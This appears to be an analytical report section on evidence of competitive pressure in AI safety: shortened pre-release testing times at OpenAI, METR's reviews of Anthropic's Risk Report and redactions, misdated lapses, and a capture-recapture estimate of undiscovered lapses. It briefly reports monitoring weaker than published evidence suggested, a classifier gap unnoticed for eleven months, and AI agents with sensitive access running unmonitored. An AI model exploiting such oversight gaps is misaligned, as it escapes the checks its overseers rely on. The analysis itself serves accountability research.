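A developer that promises to test its models before release can keep that promise with six months of tests or with six days. Shorter testing is therefore a likely way for competition to lower safety standards without changing written commitments. Most of the public evidence on testing time comes from journalists' reports about OpenAI.

| Model | Released | Reported time for safety tests |
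|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers |

The Washington Post reported the figure for GPT-4o in July 2024, and the Financial Times reported the other two in April 2025. According to the Financial Times, people familiar with the tests attributed the shorter times to competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. If so, a week of similar tests could have missed them.

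The decline is large, but the three figures measure somewhat different things. The GPT-4 figure covers a broad period of safety work, while the o3 figure describes the access some individual testers had. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. An automated test might do in an afternoon what once took a team several weeks, so fewer days does not necessarily mean less testing. Figures for three models from one company also cannot show that developers were responding to each other.

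A better record would list when testers received each model, which version they received, what they tested and how many hours they spent. Researchers could then compare tests of similar difficulty and check whether they became shorter after a rival announced a release. The record would also have to include tests that developers abandoned, because otherwise a company could look more thorough by reporting only the tests it finished.

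### What outside reviewers can see

Reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, offer a rare comparison between what a developer publishes and what it knows. Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risks from its models and its safeguards against them, including its monitoring of models used by its own staff. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access to the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

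Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A scorecard based on the published report would probably have rated the monitoring too highly. This evidence comes from only one section of one company's report, and the reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but METR says nothing was redacted and the conclusions did not change.

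METR had much greater access for a later review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's report said about this speedup. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

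The two statements are compatible, but someone recording whether the speedup had reached 2 would have entered "no" from the public version and "uncertain" from the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Safety policies often attach duties to such thresholds, so a small difference in wording can decide whether a company appears to have met its commitments.

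Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Competition can therefore lead a company to withhold the evidence researchers need to detect a race, even if the company has not lowered its standards.

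Dates are another source of error. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, disclosed that a classifier, an automated filter meant to block dangerous uses, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. A researcher who dated the lapse by its disclosure would see a sudden failure in August 2026, long after the gap had opened, and might link it to something a rival had done that summer.

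A developer that publishes its own lapses also has a worse record than if it had never looked for them or never published them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses several other lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

This problem is about to become more serious for anyone comparing Anthropic with its own past. In October 2026 the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The evaluators will probably find more lapses than before, even if Anthropic's conduct stays the same or improves. METR could partly correct for this by using its new access to check records from before October and dating each lapse by when it happened.

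Two separate searches could also help estimate how many lapses nobody has found. Suppose Anthropic's staff list 12 lapses, and METR finds 10 without seeing the list, including 6 that are on it. METR has found half of the lapses the staff knew about. If it also found half of all lapses, there were about 20, of which 4 are on neither list. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It works only if the searches are independent, but METR may rely on the same logs as Anthropic's staff. Both would then tend to miss the same lapses, and the true number would be higher than 20.
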